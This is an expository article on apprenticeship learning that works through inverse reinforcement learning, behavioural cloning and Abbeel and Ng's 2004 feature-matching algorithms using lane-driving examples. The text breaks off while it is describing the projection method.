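# Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning and continuous inverse optimal control

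## Learning a task by watching an expert

The goal of apprenticeship learning is for a machine to perform a task about as well as an expert after watching the expert do it. One method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program uses the recorded behaviour to infer a reward function, a numerical score for how good each situation is, and then works out behaviour that earns a high score. The method belongs to robotics and machine learning, and control engineering has an older, related one. IRL suits tasks that people do well but cannot put into a formula.

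Driving is easier to demonstrate than to describe as a score for a machine to maximise. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver trades off: a safe following distance, room to the curb and to any pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. An engineer would have to put an exact weight on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights. They remark in a footnote that a driver may be maximising "personal happiness", but an algorithm cannot use that goal until somebody expresses happiness as a function of the positions and speeds of cars. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating.

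### A driving task in numbers

The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

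Suppose a car is on a two-lane road and the state is the lane it is in, right or left. At each step the driver either keeps the lane or tries to switch. Keeping the lane always works, but switching works with probability 0.8 because another car sometimes fills the gap. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left.

A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action. One policy for this road is to keep in the right lane and to switch back whenever the car is in the left one. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

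$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of a reward now, a reward two steps ahead for 0.81, and so on. Starting in the right lane, the policy collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting in the left lane, it collects nothing at first, then reaches the right lane with probability 0.8 or stays put with probability 0.2. So V(left) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V(left)), which gives about 8.78. A driver who never changes lanes also gets 10 from the right lane, but 0 from the left. The first policy is optimal because no other policy does better from either lane.

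In reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a policy with a high value. Abbeel and Ng instead start with an MDP without a reward, which they write as MDP\R, and a set of demonstrations.

### Copying the actions

The direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits a function from states to actions using a record of what the expert did, much as one would fit a classifier from photographs to labels. It does not use a reward. Most of the work before 2004 that Abbeel and Ng cite used this method, and it had early successes. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. It was first trained on simulated roads. Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network learned from a human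 driver's reactions in under five minutes and steered a modified Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour on paved and unpaved roads. Its single hidden layer had five units, according to Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*.

The weakness of cloning is that a good driver's record doesn't show what to do after a mistake. On the two-lane road, an expert who starts in the right lane stays there, so a hundred steps of demonstration contain a hundred copies of "right lane, keep" and no example of what to do in the left lane. If the cloned policy switches lanes by mistake, it has no data to guide it. In their experiments, Abbeel and Ng used the simplest form of cloning as a baseline, which repeats the expert's action in any state the expert visited and chooses at random everywhere else.

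In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier's answer to one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next, but a driving policy's actions determine what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors therefore compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the length of the task. A longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps to lose after one. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If the policy recovers from each mistake at once, it loses about 0.1 steps per drive. If it never recovers, it loses every step from its first mistake onward, and the expected loss is about 5 steps. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the loss to 0.2 steps if the policy recovers, but raises it to about 19 steps, nearly four times as much, if it doesn't.

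*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on the squared dependence on the horizon in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as it learns. For a deterministic expert, plain cloning already attains a bound of this form: the number of states times the squared horizon, divided by the number of demonstrations.

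That result is for tasks with a finite list of states. The drift can be far worse when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and joint torques do. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the system itself is stable, because of the feedback loop between the system and a slightly wrong policy. The paper also finds that expert data with good coverage of the state space avoids this compounding of errors, even when the system is unstable.

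Most remedies therefore change the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the best-known one, DAgger. The learner drives with its current policy, the expert labels every state the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains with those labels added to the training set. After a few rounds, the data include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. A less demanding remedy, one of those reviewed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), is to inject noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the data also show the expert correcting small deviations. It is not certain how much of DAgger's practical advantage comes from reducing the drift. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that experiments comparing DAgger with cloning typically do not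 isolate the effect of the loss function used in training, and that the benefit may have sources other than the horizon.

Cloning is still useful despite these problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that all variants of cloning lack training data for the states that the policy's own errors produce, so a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to failure. But it also reports that policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. It advises looking for the cause of a failure in data coverage and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself.

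### Inferring the reward

A learner can infer the expert's reward instead of copying the expert's actions. On the two-lane road, the expert stays in the right lane although switching is possible. An optimal driver would have switched if left-lane steps were worth more, so the right lane must be worth at least as much as the left. A car in the left lane therefore does well to switch back. The expert never demonstrated this manoeuvre, but the learner can derive it from the reward and its knowledge of how lane changes work. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example. A robot that clones an expert's routes across a city learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no action to copy at an intersection the expert never passed. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can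 plan a route there too.

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) state the question as whether one can recover the reward from an optimal policy and the dynamics (the rule for how states follow from actions). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in this form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, apprenticeship and the scientific study of what a natural system, such as a foraging bee, is optimising.

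Their starting point was an exact condition on the reward under which a given policy is optimal. The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its main step. Write $a_1$ for whatever action the expert takes in each state (here, keep in the right lane and switch in the left). An action is worth the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action the driver picks, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action $a$ leads to. With $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under $a$, this reads $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$, where the curved sign means "at least as large in every state". The value obeys $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, and hence $V = (I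 - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, with $I$ the identity matrix. Putting this in gives the condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in full:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

On the two-lane road, the expression requires only that the reward of the right lane be at least as large as that of the left. The reward pairs (1, 0), (1, 0.99) and (−1, −50), with the right lane listed first, all satisfy it.

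The reward (0, 0) also satisfies the condition. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero in every state, so the expert's policy is optimal, as is every other policy. In the formula, R = 0 makes the left-hand side zero, which meets the requirement that it be at least zero. This holds for any task, expert and dynamics. A reward of zero is therefore always a valid solution of the IRL problem, but it is useless because a learner that optimises it may do anything.

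The observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue in every version of the problem they treated. More data does not remove it. Russell had already noted in 1998 that the reward cannot be identified even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

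Ng and Russell chose among the valid rewards by rule of thumb. They preferred a reward under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, within a fixed limit on the size of rewards, and they added a penalty on large rewards to keep the solution simple. Both rules fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the first rule gives 1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. This is sensible, but the size of the gap comes from the rule, not from the driver's behaviour. The penalty also needs care, because on this road the program returns zero for both lanes if the penalty's weight is above about 1.95.

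Cloning needs no reward function, so inferring one is extra work. Abbeel and Ng justify it by arguing that a task is better defined by its reward function than by a policy or a value function, because the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" of the three. They write that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this premise, and Ng and Russell had used almost the same words four years earlier. The premise is somewhat plausible. A few reward weights can stand for a policy that would otherwise need an entry for each of thousands of traffic situations. If the traffic changes, the old actions may be wrong even though the old preferences still hold. And a learner with a different body or engine may be unable to use the expert's actions, as Gammelli and colleagues note, but can still plan for the expert's goal.

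The claim that a reward function is a succinct, robust and transferable description of a task is an assumption, not a finding. It concerns the true reward, whereas a learner infers only some reward compatible with the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any demonstrations and is as succinct as a reward can be, but it is no use in a new setting. Each inferred reward therefore has to be tested for robustness and transferability.

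The idea of working back from behaviour to an objective is older than the name IRL. Osa and colleagues trace inverse optimal control, the engineers' term, to work by Kalman in 1964. Engineers usually speak of minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term inverse optimal control for learning the map from states to actions, which is closer to cloning, but here it means the search for the objective. Researchers studying human movement had a related idea, and Abbeel and Ng mention the minimum-jerk principle of 1984, which explains primate limb movements as the pursuit of a simple objective. However, researchers in that field usually wrote the objective by hand and then checked it against the behaviour.

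### Actions, performance and reward

A program that learns from an expert can be designed to copy the expert's actions, match the expert's performance, or recover the expert's reward function. Achieving one of these goals does not guarantee achieving another.

A policy trained to copy the expert's action in each state can match the expert 999 times in 1,000 and still do badly over a long drive, because its occasional mistakes can lead it into states the expert never visited. Copying the expert's path can also be the wrong goal. Abbeel and Ng mention earlier work that penalized a robot arm for leaving a demonstrated path, which suits an arm whose task is to repeat that path. But highway traffic is different every time, and a car that retraced the expert's path could hit another vehicle.

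A learner equals the expert's performance if it collects about as much reward as the expert does, measured by the expert's true reward. Its actions may differ from the expert's, and so may the reward it learns from. On the two-lane road, where the expert's true reward is (1, 0), a learner that uses (1, 0.99) still finds the right policy and loses nothing. But a reward that satisfies Ng and Russell's condition does not guarantee equal performance. The zero reward satisfies it, yet a learner that uses the zero reward may stay in the left lane forever and collect 0, where the expert would have collected 8.78.

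Recovering the reward is the most demanding aim. The biologist studying the bee needs the reward itself, and so does anyone who wants to apply the expert's goal in new circumstances, where the rewards (1, 0.99) and (1, 0) may well lead to different choices. If there is a small toll for using the right lane, say 0.1 a step, a driver with the first reward moves left, while a driver with the second stays in the right lane.

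Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance. They assumed that the expert is trying, not necessarily successfully, to maximise a weighted sum of known properties of the state. They claimed that their algorithm produces a policy that does about as well as the expert on that unknown sum, but acknowledged that it may never find the expert's weights.

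## Feature expectations and the guarantee that rests on them

Abbeel and Ng could aim for the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights because they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Under that assumption, a policy's value depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates, so a learner that accumulates the same amounts as the expert earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

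### The value of a policy as a weighted sum

Let φ(s) be a list of k features of the state s, each between 0 and 1. On a highway, one feature might equal 1 when the car is in the right lane, and another might equal 1 during a collision. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's true reward is R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s), where the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". The learner knows φ but not w\*. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Putting this reward into the definition of value gives

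$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right] = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right] = w\cdot\underbrace{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]}_{\mu(\pi)}$$

The weights are constants, so they factor out of the expectation. This leaves μ(π), a vector of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the discounted total of one feature, averaged over the starting states and all later chance events.

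Take γ = 0.9 and a single feature for the right lane, and suppose for now that lane changes always work. A car that stays in the right lane accumulates 10, as before. A car that starts there and changes lanes at every step is in the right lane every second step, so it accumulates 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. If the feature's weight is 0.5, the two policies are worth 5 and 2.63.

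A learner can also reach amounts between these two by mixing the policies. It tosses a coin at the start of the run to pick one policy, then follows it until the end. If it picks the first policy with probability λ, the mixed policy has feature expectations λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), so a fair coin gives 7.63 here. The learner must toss only once per run. If it tossed again at every step, the car would accumulate about 6.90, because each move to the left lane also prevents it from keeping right on the next step.

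Successor features are closely related to μ(π). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines them as the expected discounted sum of features after a particular first action in a particular state. On the two-lane road of the previous section, lane changes succeed with probability 0.8. If the policy is to return to the right lane and stay there, the successor feature is 8.78 for "left lane, switch" and 7.90 for "left lane, keep", which is lower because the car wastes a step. Feature expectations average these values over the starting states and the policy's first actions. Successor features let a program evaluate one policy under many known rewards, which helps when tasks share their dynamics and differ only in their weights, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains. In apprenticeship learning the weights are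 unknown, and feature expectations are useful because they allow a comparison that holds for all possible weights.

### From matched features to matched value

Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose a learner has found a policy π whose own feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. For any weights w of length at most 1, the two policies' values differ by

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E| = |w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

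The first inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The true weight vector has length at most 1 because the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1, and a vector's length never exceeds that sum.

The inequality holds for every such w, so the learner needs no information about the true w. It also holds however well the expert performs, so if the expert drives badly by their own standards, the learner will drive about equally badly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the exact case, in which identical feature expectations mean identical reward under any linear reward function.

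Matching feature expectations to within ε is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every weight vector of length at most 1. If μ(π) and μ_E are more than ε apart, let w be the unit vector pointing from one to the other. Under those weights, the two policies' values differ by the distance between μ(π) and μ_E, which exceeds ε. A learner could allow a larger mismatch only if it could rule out some weights.

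The assumption about the sum of the weights also supports a tighter bound, under which the values differ by no more than the largest gap in any single feature. With 64 features that are each off by 0.1, the distance is 0.8 but the largest gap is 0.1. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this tighter bound as a baseline, but objects that even this version guards against the worst possible reward, which may be extremely unlikely given what the expert did. That is a fair criticism of the bound as an estimate of the actual loss, but the guarantee still holds.

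The mathematics is short and sound, but whether the guarantee applies to an actual driver depends on four premises: the reward is linear in the features, the designer knows the features, the learner can estimate μ_E, and the learner can do in its own environment what the expert did.

### Rewards that the features do not capture

Abbeel and Ng argue that assuming a linear reward restricts little if the features are rich enough, even though people's preferences are rarely exact weighted sums of a few measurements. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. But adding features increases k, which requires more demonstrations.

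Suppose the features leave something out, so that the true reward is R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s) + e(s), where the missing term e(s) never exceeds ‖e‖∞ in size. The difference in value between the expert and a matching learner now has an extra part, the expert's discounted total of e minus the learner's. Each total is at most ‖e‖∞(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ) in size, so

$$|V(\pi_E)-V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon+\frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

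The loss reaches this limit if the expert always stays where e is as high as possible and the learner where it is as low as possible, while their features agree to within ε in the least favourable direction. Abbeel and Ng call the degradation graceful because the extra loss is O(‖e‖∞), meaning proportional to the size of the missing term. That is correct for a fixed discount factor, but the notation omits a multiplier of 20 at γ = 0.9 and of 200 at γ = 0.99. The extra loss is at most 2‖e‖∞ as a share of the largest total a policy could earn, which is 1/(1 − γ), so a missing term of 0.05 can add a loss of a tenth of that total. The word "graceful" is reasonable for small omissions but misleading for large ones.

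A driver who avoids cyclists shows the effect of omitting an important feature. Suppose the true reward is 0.3 for each step in the right lane and −0.7 for each step close to a cyclist. Cyclists ride at the right edge and are present a tenth of the time. The expert moves left exactly when one appears, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted total of right-lane steps is 9 and its value is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The designer has provided only the lane feature. A learner that also spends nine tenths of its time in the right lane, but moves left at moments unrelated to cyclists, matches the expert exactly on that feature. It passes close to nine cyclists in ten, so its value is only 2.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.07, and comparing feature expectations does not reveal the error.

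The designer can add the feature only if the state description includes the positions of cyclists. Otherwise, even one feature per state will not help, because a feature is a function of the state, and the expert's lane changes will look like random noise in the data. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore describe the framework as one in which the features are both known and observable.

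More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a teacher whose learner lacks some of the relevant features, and concludes that demonstrations alone cannot in general give a reasonable guarantee. It measures the danger by the "teaching risk", which is how far the true weights point in directions the learner's features do not capture. For the driver above, the teaching risk is 0.7. The remedy is for the teacher to supply features as well as demonstrations. The paper restricts her to a fixed list of features, because a teacher who could supply any feature would supply the true reward, which would make the demonstrations pointless. Abbeel and Ng's method spares the designer from specifying the weights, but someone must still identify the relevant features, such as those concerning cyclists.

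### How many demonstrations the estimate needs

The learner has no direct access to μ_E, so it estimates it by averaging the discounted feature totals over m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng write this estimate as μ̂_E. Real runs end, but this causes little error if they are long enough. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to any feature's total.

Abbeel and Ng's second theorem gives a number of runs that suffices. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expectation: the chance of an error above τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). A feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ brings it into the right range. The chance that at least one of the k features has a scaled error above τ is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Now set

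$$\tau=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

If no scaled error exceeds τ, each feature is off by at most ε/(2√k), and the whole vector by at most √k times that, or ε/2. The other half of ε is the allowance for the search for a matching policy. Requiring the chance of failure to be at most δ and solving for m gives

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With 64 features, a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible total (ε(1 − γ) = 0.1) and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives 12,800 × log 2,560, or about 100,000 runs.

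Recording 100,000 drives to teach one task is impractical, but the theorem gives only a sufficient number. A task may need far fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account how little an expert's runs may vary. Much of the number also comes from the choice of distance, since the factor k in front of the logarithm is there only to convert errors in single features into the length of a vector. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) measures the error by the worst single feature and needs 2·log(2k/δ)/ε² samples, about 1,570 for the same figures, although it draws them from the expert's long-run behaviour and not from separate runs. The same reduction is possible in Abbeel and Ng's setting because, as shown above, the largest gap in any single feature already limits the loss in value, but the learner would then have to use that measure to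 search for a policy too.

In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng estimated each driver's feature expectations from a single two-minute run. A long run through varied traffic can give good averages, but the theorem's guarantee applies only to independent runs that each begin from the start, so it does not cover this case.

A small sample can also produce an estimate that no policy can match. Suppose the expert on the two-lane road starts in the left lane and switches right. If the gap is free in every recorded run, the car is in the right lane from the second step on, and the estimate is 9. Because one attempt in five fails, the true expectation is 8.78, which no policy can exceed. Abbeel and Ng's published proof is complete only for estimates that some mixture of policies can match. They cover the other estimates in a longer version, which *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*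 (2025) cites as supplementary material obtained from Abbeel and Ng.

*Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-draa, 2010) examines how much such errors matter in practice. The experiments used maximum margin planning and one other method, but not the 2004 algorithm itself. Maximum margin planning is a later technique that relies on the same averages and looks for weights under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. The task was to move around a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and the reward depends on the region. The demonstrations were ten runs of 50 steps.

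Their remedy, bootstrapping, uses the known dynamics and the assumption that the expert acts optimally, both of which plain averaging ignores. The learner considers only policies that agree with the expert in every state the expert visited, finds the best of these under the current weights, and computes its feature expectations exactly. On the two-lane road, a learner that has recorded "switch" in the left lane and "keep" in the right, and knows that switching works four times in five, would get 8.78 however lucky the recorded runs were.

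The table gives the average reward per step that Boularias and Chaib-draa report for three of their six grids. The last column shows a baseline that uses no reward and copies the majority action among the nearest states the expert visited.

| Grid and number of features | Expert | Margin planning, plain averages | Margin planning, bootstrapped | Nearest-state copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, 16 features | 0.467 | 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.464 |
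| 16 × 16, 256 features | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.383 | 0.406 |
| 24 × 24, 576 features | 0.310 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.281 |

With plain averages the learner earned almost no reward, and in the first two rows bootstrapping closed nearly the whole gap. In the last row every cell has its own feature, which is close to the extreme case Abbeel and Ng mention, and the grid has more cells than the demonstrations had steps. Boularias and Chaib-draa attribute the failure to a lack of any information about the rewards of unvisited states. The copying baseline did well throughout because neighbouring cells on an open grid mostly require the same move. Copying did poorly on two simulated racetracks, where bootstrapped margin planning came close to the expert. Plain averages worked on the track with a fixed starting position, where the demonstrations covered most of the states a car could reach, but failed on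 the track with random starts.

These results make a good case that the estimate of μ_E is a weak point when chance plays a large part and demonstrations are few. Boularias and Chaib-draa also claim that any algorithm using the same averages would do similarly badly, but their experiments do not establish this. Bootstrapping needs an expert who is close to optimal, whereas the 2004 guarantee holds for any expert. It also makes the optimisation harder, since the search may stop at a locally best solution. In a follow-up, *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples* (2013), Boularias and Chaib-draa instead generated extra examples from the policy implied by a first learned reward, or transferred the expert's actions to similar, unvisited parts of the state space.

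### A learner with a different car

The inequality behind the guarantee compares two vectors and has no term for the dynamics. It holds even if the expert drove a sports car and the learner drives a truck, as long as the features mean the same thing and μ(π) describes the truck's actual behavior. However, different dynamics can make it impossible to match the expert. If the learner's lane changes succeed only half the time, it can accumulate at most 8.18 from the left lane, against the expert's 8.78, so every policy falls short by at least 0.60. If its lane changes always succeed, it could accumulate 9 and would have to waste time on purpose to match the expert.

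A wrong model of the dynamics is more dangerous than a weak car. A learner that computes μ(π) in a simulator with the expert's success rate of 0.8 will find a policy that seems to match the expert perfectly, stop searching, and then collect 8.18 on the road. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) analyses differences between the expert's and the learner's dynamics for a later method, maximum causal entropy IRL. It bounds the loss in terms of the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities and shows that the bound is tight. A small difference in dynamics therefore causes a limited loss, provided the learner's model of its own car is right.

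### Matching only on average

Mixed policies create a difficulty even when all four premises seem to hold. Let a single feature measure how closely a car follows the one ahead, from 0 (far behind) to 1 (bumper to bumper). The expert keeps to 0.5 and accumulates 5. A reckless driver accumulates 10 and an overcautious one 0. A mixed policy that picks either with equal probability also accumulates 5 on average, so it matches the expert's feature expectation exactly even though it never drives like the expert.

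If the reward is linear in closeness, the mixture earns exactly what the expert earns. But under such a reward the expert would have no reason to prefer the middle, because the reckless driver does better if closeness is good and the overcautious one does better if it is bad. An expert who wants a moderate distance has a reward that peaks there, for example 1 − 4(x − 0.5)² at closeness x. Under this reward, which is not linear in x, the expert earns 10 and the mixture earns 0. Using separate features for near, medium and far makes the reward linear in the features again. The expert's totals are then (0, 10, 0) and the mixture's are (5, 0, 5), which are about 12.2 apart. Abbeel and Ng similarly divided the distance to the nearest car into ten features in their driving simulator.

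Even with better features, the guarantee covers only expected totals. Suppose the reckless driver accumulates 1 unit of collisions, the overcautious driver none and the expert 0.5. A linear reward is sensible for collisions, and over a large fleet the mixture does as much damage as the expert would. But the mixture picks one driver at random for each run, so half the passengers spend the entire trip with the reckless driver. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect someone who cares about the risk on each trip. It also averages over starting states. The version that Abbeel and Ng prove allows a learner to do worse than the expert from some starting states if it does better from others, whereas Gammelli and colleagues ask for a match from every starting state.

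An alternative is to use one of the component policies instead of the mixture. If the mixture's average equals the expert's value, some component must do at least as well as the expert. Which one depends on the unknown weights, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person examine the policies and choose. That reintroduces human judgement, though recognising acceptable driving is easier than writing down weights for it.

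A stricter alternative is to match the discounted frequency with which the expert takes each action in each state. These frequencies contain more information than feature expectations. Weighting the features of each state-action pair by its frequency and summing gives μ(π), but many different sets of frequencies give the same μ(π), as the reckless and overcautious pair shows. Matching the frequencies reproduces the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits, but it requires a lot of data because it amounts to having one feature per state-action pair.

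Visit frequencies also make it possible to replace a mixture with a single policy that randomises at each step. The even mixture of staying right and changing lanes at every step has discounted frequencies of 5 for "right lane, keep" and about 2.63 for "right lane, switch". A driver who keeps the right lane with probability 5/7.63, or about 0.66, and always returns from the left lane accumulates the same discounted time in the right lane, 7.63, without choosing between the two policies at random at the start. The replacement changes less for the mixture of reckless and overcautious drivers, because they follow at different distances and so are seldom in the same state. A car that begins a run close behind another will mostly go on driving recklessly.

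## The 2004 algorithm: finding a policy that matches the expert

A policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's earns within ε of what the expert earns, so the learner now has to search for such a policy. It cannot try every policy, because even the grid on which Abbeel and Ng tested their method, with 16,384 cells and four moves, allows 4^16,384 deterministic policies alone. Their algorithm instead builds a short list of policies. In each round, the learner picks reward weights, runs a planner (any reinforcement-learning program that finds the best policy for a given reward) and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when a mixture of the listed policies comes close enough to the expert. The algorithm's two versions, max-margin and projection, differ in how the learner picks the next weights.

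### The max-margin method

The learner has an estimate of the expert's feature expectations μ_E and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Run the planner with the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, or estimate them by simulation, add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

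Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. If the expert is good at the task, then under the right reward the expert should beat the alternatives, so the learner looks for weights that make the expert's lead as large as possible:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu^{(j)}+t \;\text{ for every listed policy } j,\qquad \|w\|_2\le 1$$

Each listed policy adds one constraint. The limit on the length of w stops the learner from increasing the margin by scaling up all the weights. Because that limit involves the squares of the weights, the problem is a quadratic program rather than a linear program like Ng and Russell's in 2000. Standard software can solve both.

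The expert and each listed policy are points in a space with one axis per feature. Mixtures of the listed policies fill the region between their points, called the convex hull. The margin t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest point of that region. It cannot be larger, because for any mixture μ the expert's lead w·(μ_E − μ) is at most the distance between the two points. The learner can attain that distance by pointing w from the nearest mixture toward the expert.

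The planner then returns the best policy for w. If the demonstrations give μ_E exactly, this policy scores at least as well as the expert under w, because the expert's policy was among the candidates. The expert therefore no longer leads under w, and the learner has to find different weights in the next round. The new policy also extends the region of mixtures towards the expert.

The quadratic program has the same form as the one used to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the expert's point is the only member of one group, the listed policies make up the other, and w is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. Abbeel and Ng note that an off-the-shelf support vector machine solver can therefore carry out step 2. The correspondence fails when the expert's point falls inside the region of mixtures,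 because no gap separates the groups, but t is then zero and the algorithm stops.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list is within ε of the expert. The designer can find it with another quadratic program, which minimises the distance to μ_E over all mixing probabilities, or can instead pick one listed policy by inspection, as described in the previous section. By Carathéodory's theorem, any mixture in a space of k features can be reproduced with at most k + 1 of its policies, so with 15 features the designer has to inspect at most 16.

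### One decision worked by hand

A simple example is a task with one decision and two features. Action A has features (1, 0), action B has (0, 1) and action C has (0, 0). The run ends after the action, so there is no discounting and each action's feature expectations equal its features. The expert's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4), and the learner starts with C.

In the first round the list contains only C. The best weights point from (0, 0) towards the expert. Scaled to length 1, they are w = (0.83, 0.55), and the margin is √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. Under these weights A earns 0.83, B earns 0.55 and C earns nothing, so the planner returns A.

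The list now contains C and A, whose mixtures lie on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The point on that line nearest to the expert is (0.6, 0), at a distance of 0.4. The weights pointing from there to the expert are (0, 1), and with them the planner returns B. These weights are useful for finding a missing policy, but they would describe what the expert wants poorly because they ignore the first feature, which the expert accumulates more of than the second.

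In the third round, the expert's point lies on the line between A and B, so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops. The final quadratic program gives A a weight of 60 percent and B a weight of 40 percent.

A designer who picks one action by inspection takes a risk that the mixture avoids. If the true weights are (1, 0), the expert's reward is 0.6, A's is 1 and B's is 0. The designer can do better than the expert by picking A, but has to recognise that A is the better action.

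No single reward could replace the list. If the two weights are equal and positive, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so the planner may return any of them. Under any other reward, a 60/40 mixture is never optimal. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove more generally that every reward has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, whereas some goals, including matching a given set of frequencies, may require randomising. A learner that keeps only its last set of weights and plans with them can therefore fail to match the expert even when the search has succeeded.

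### The projection method

The projection method needs no quadratic program during the search. The learner keeps a single running average $\bar\mu$ of the feature expectations found so far. When the planner returns a new policy with feature expectations μ′, the learner moves the average to the point nearest the expert on the line from $\bar\mu$ to μ′:

$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}}=\bar\mu+\alpha\,(\mu'-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu'-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu'-\bar\mu\|^2}$$

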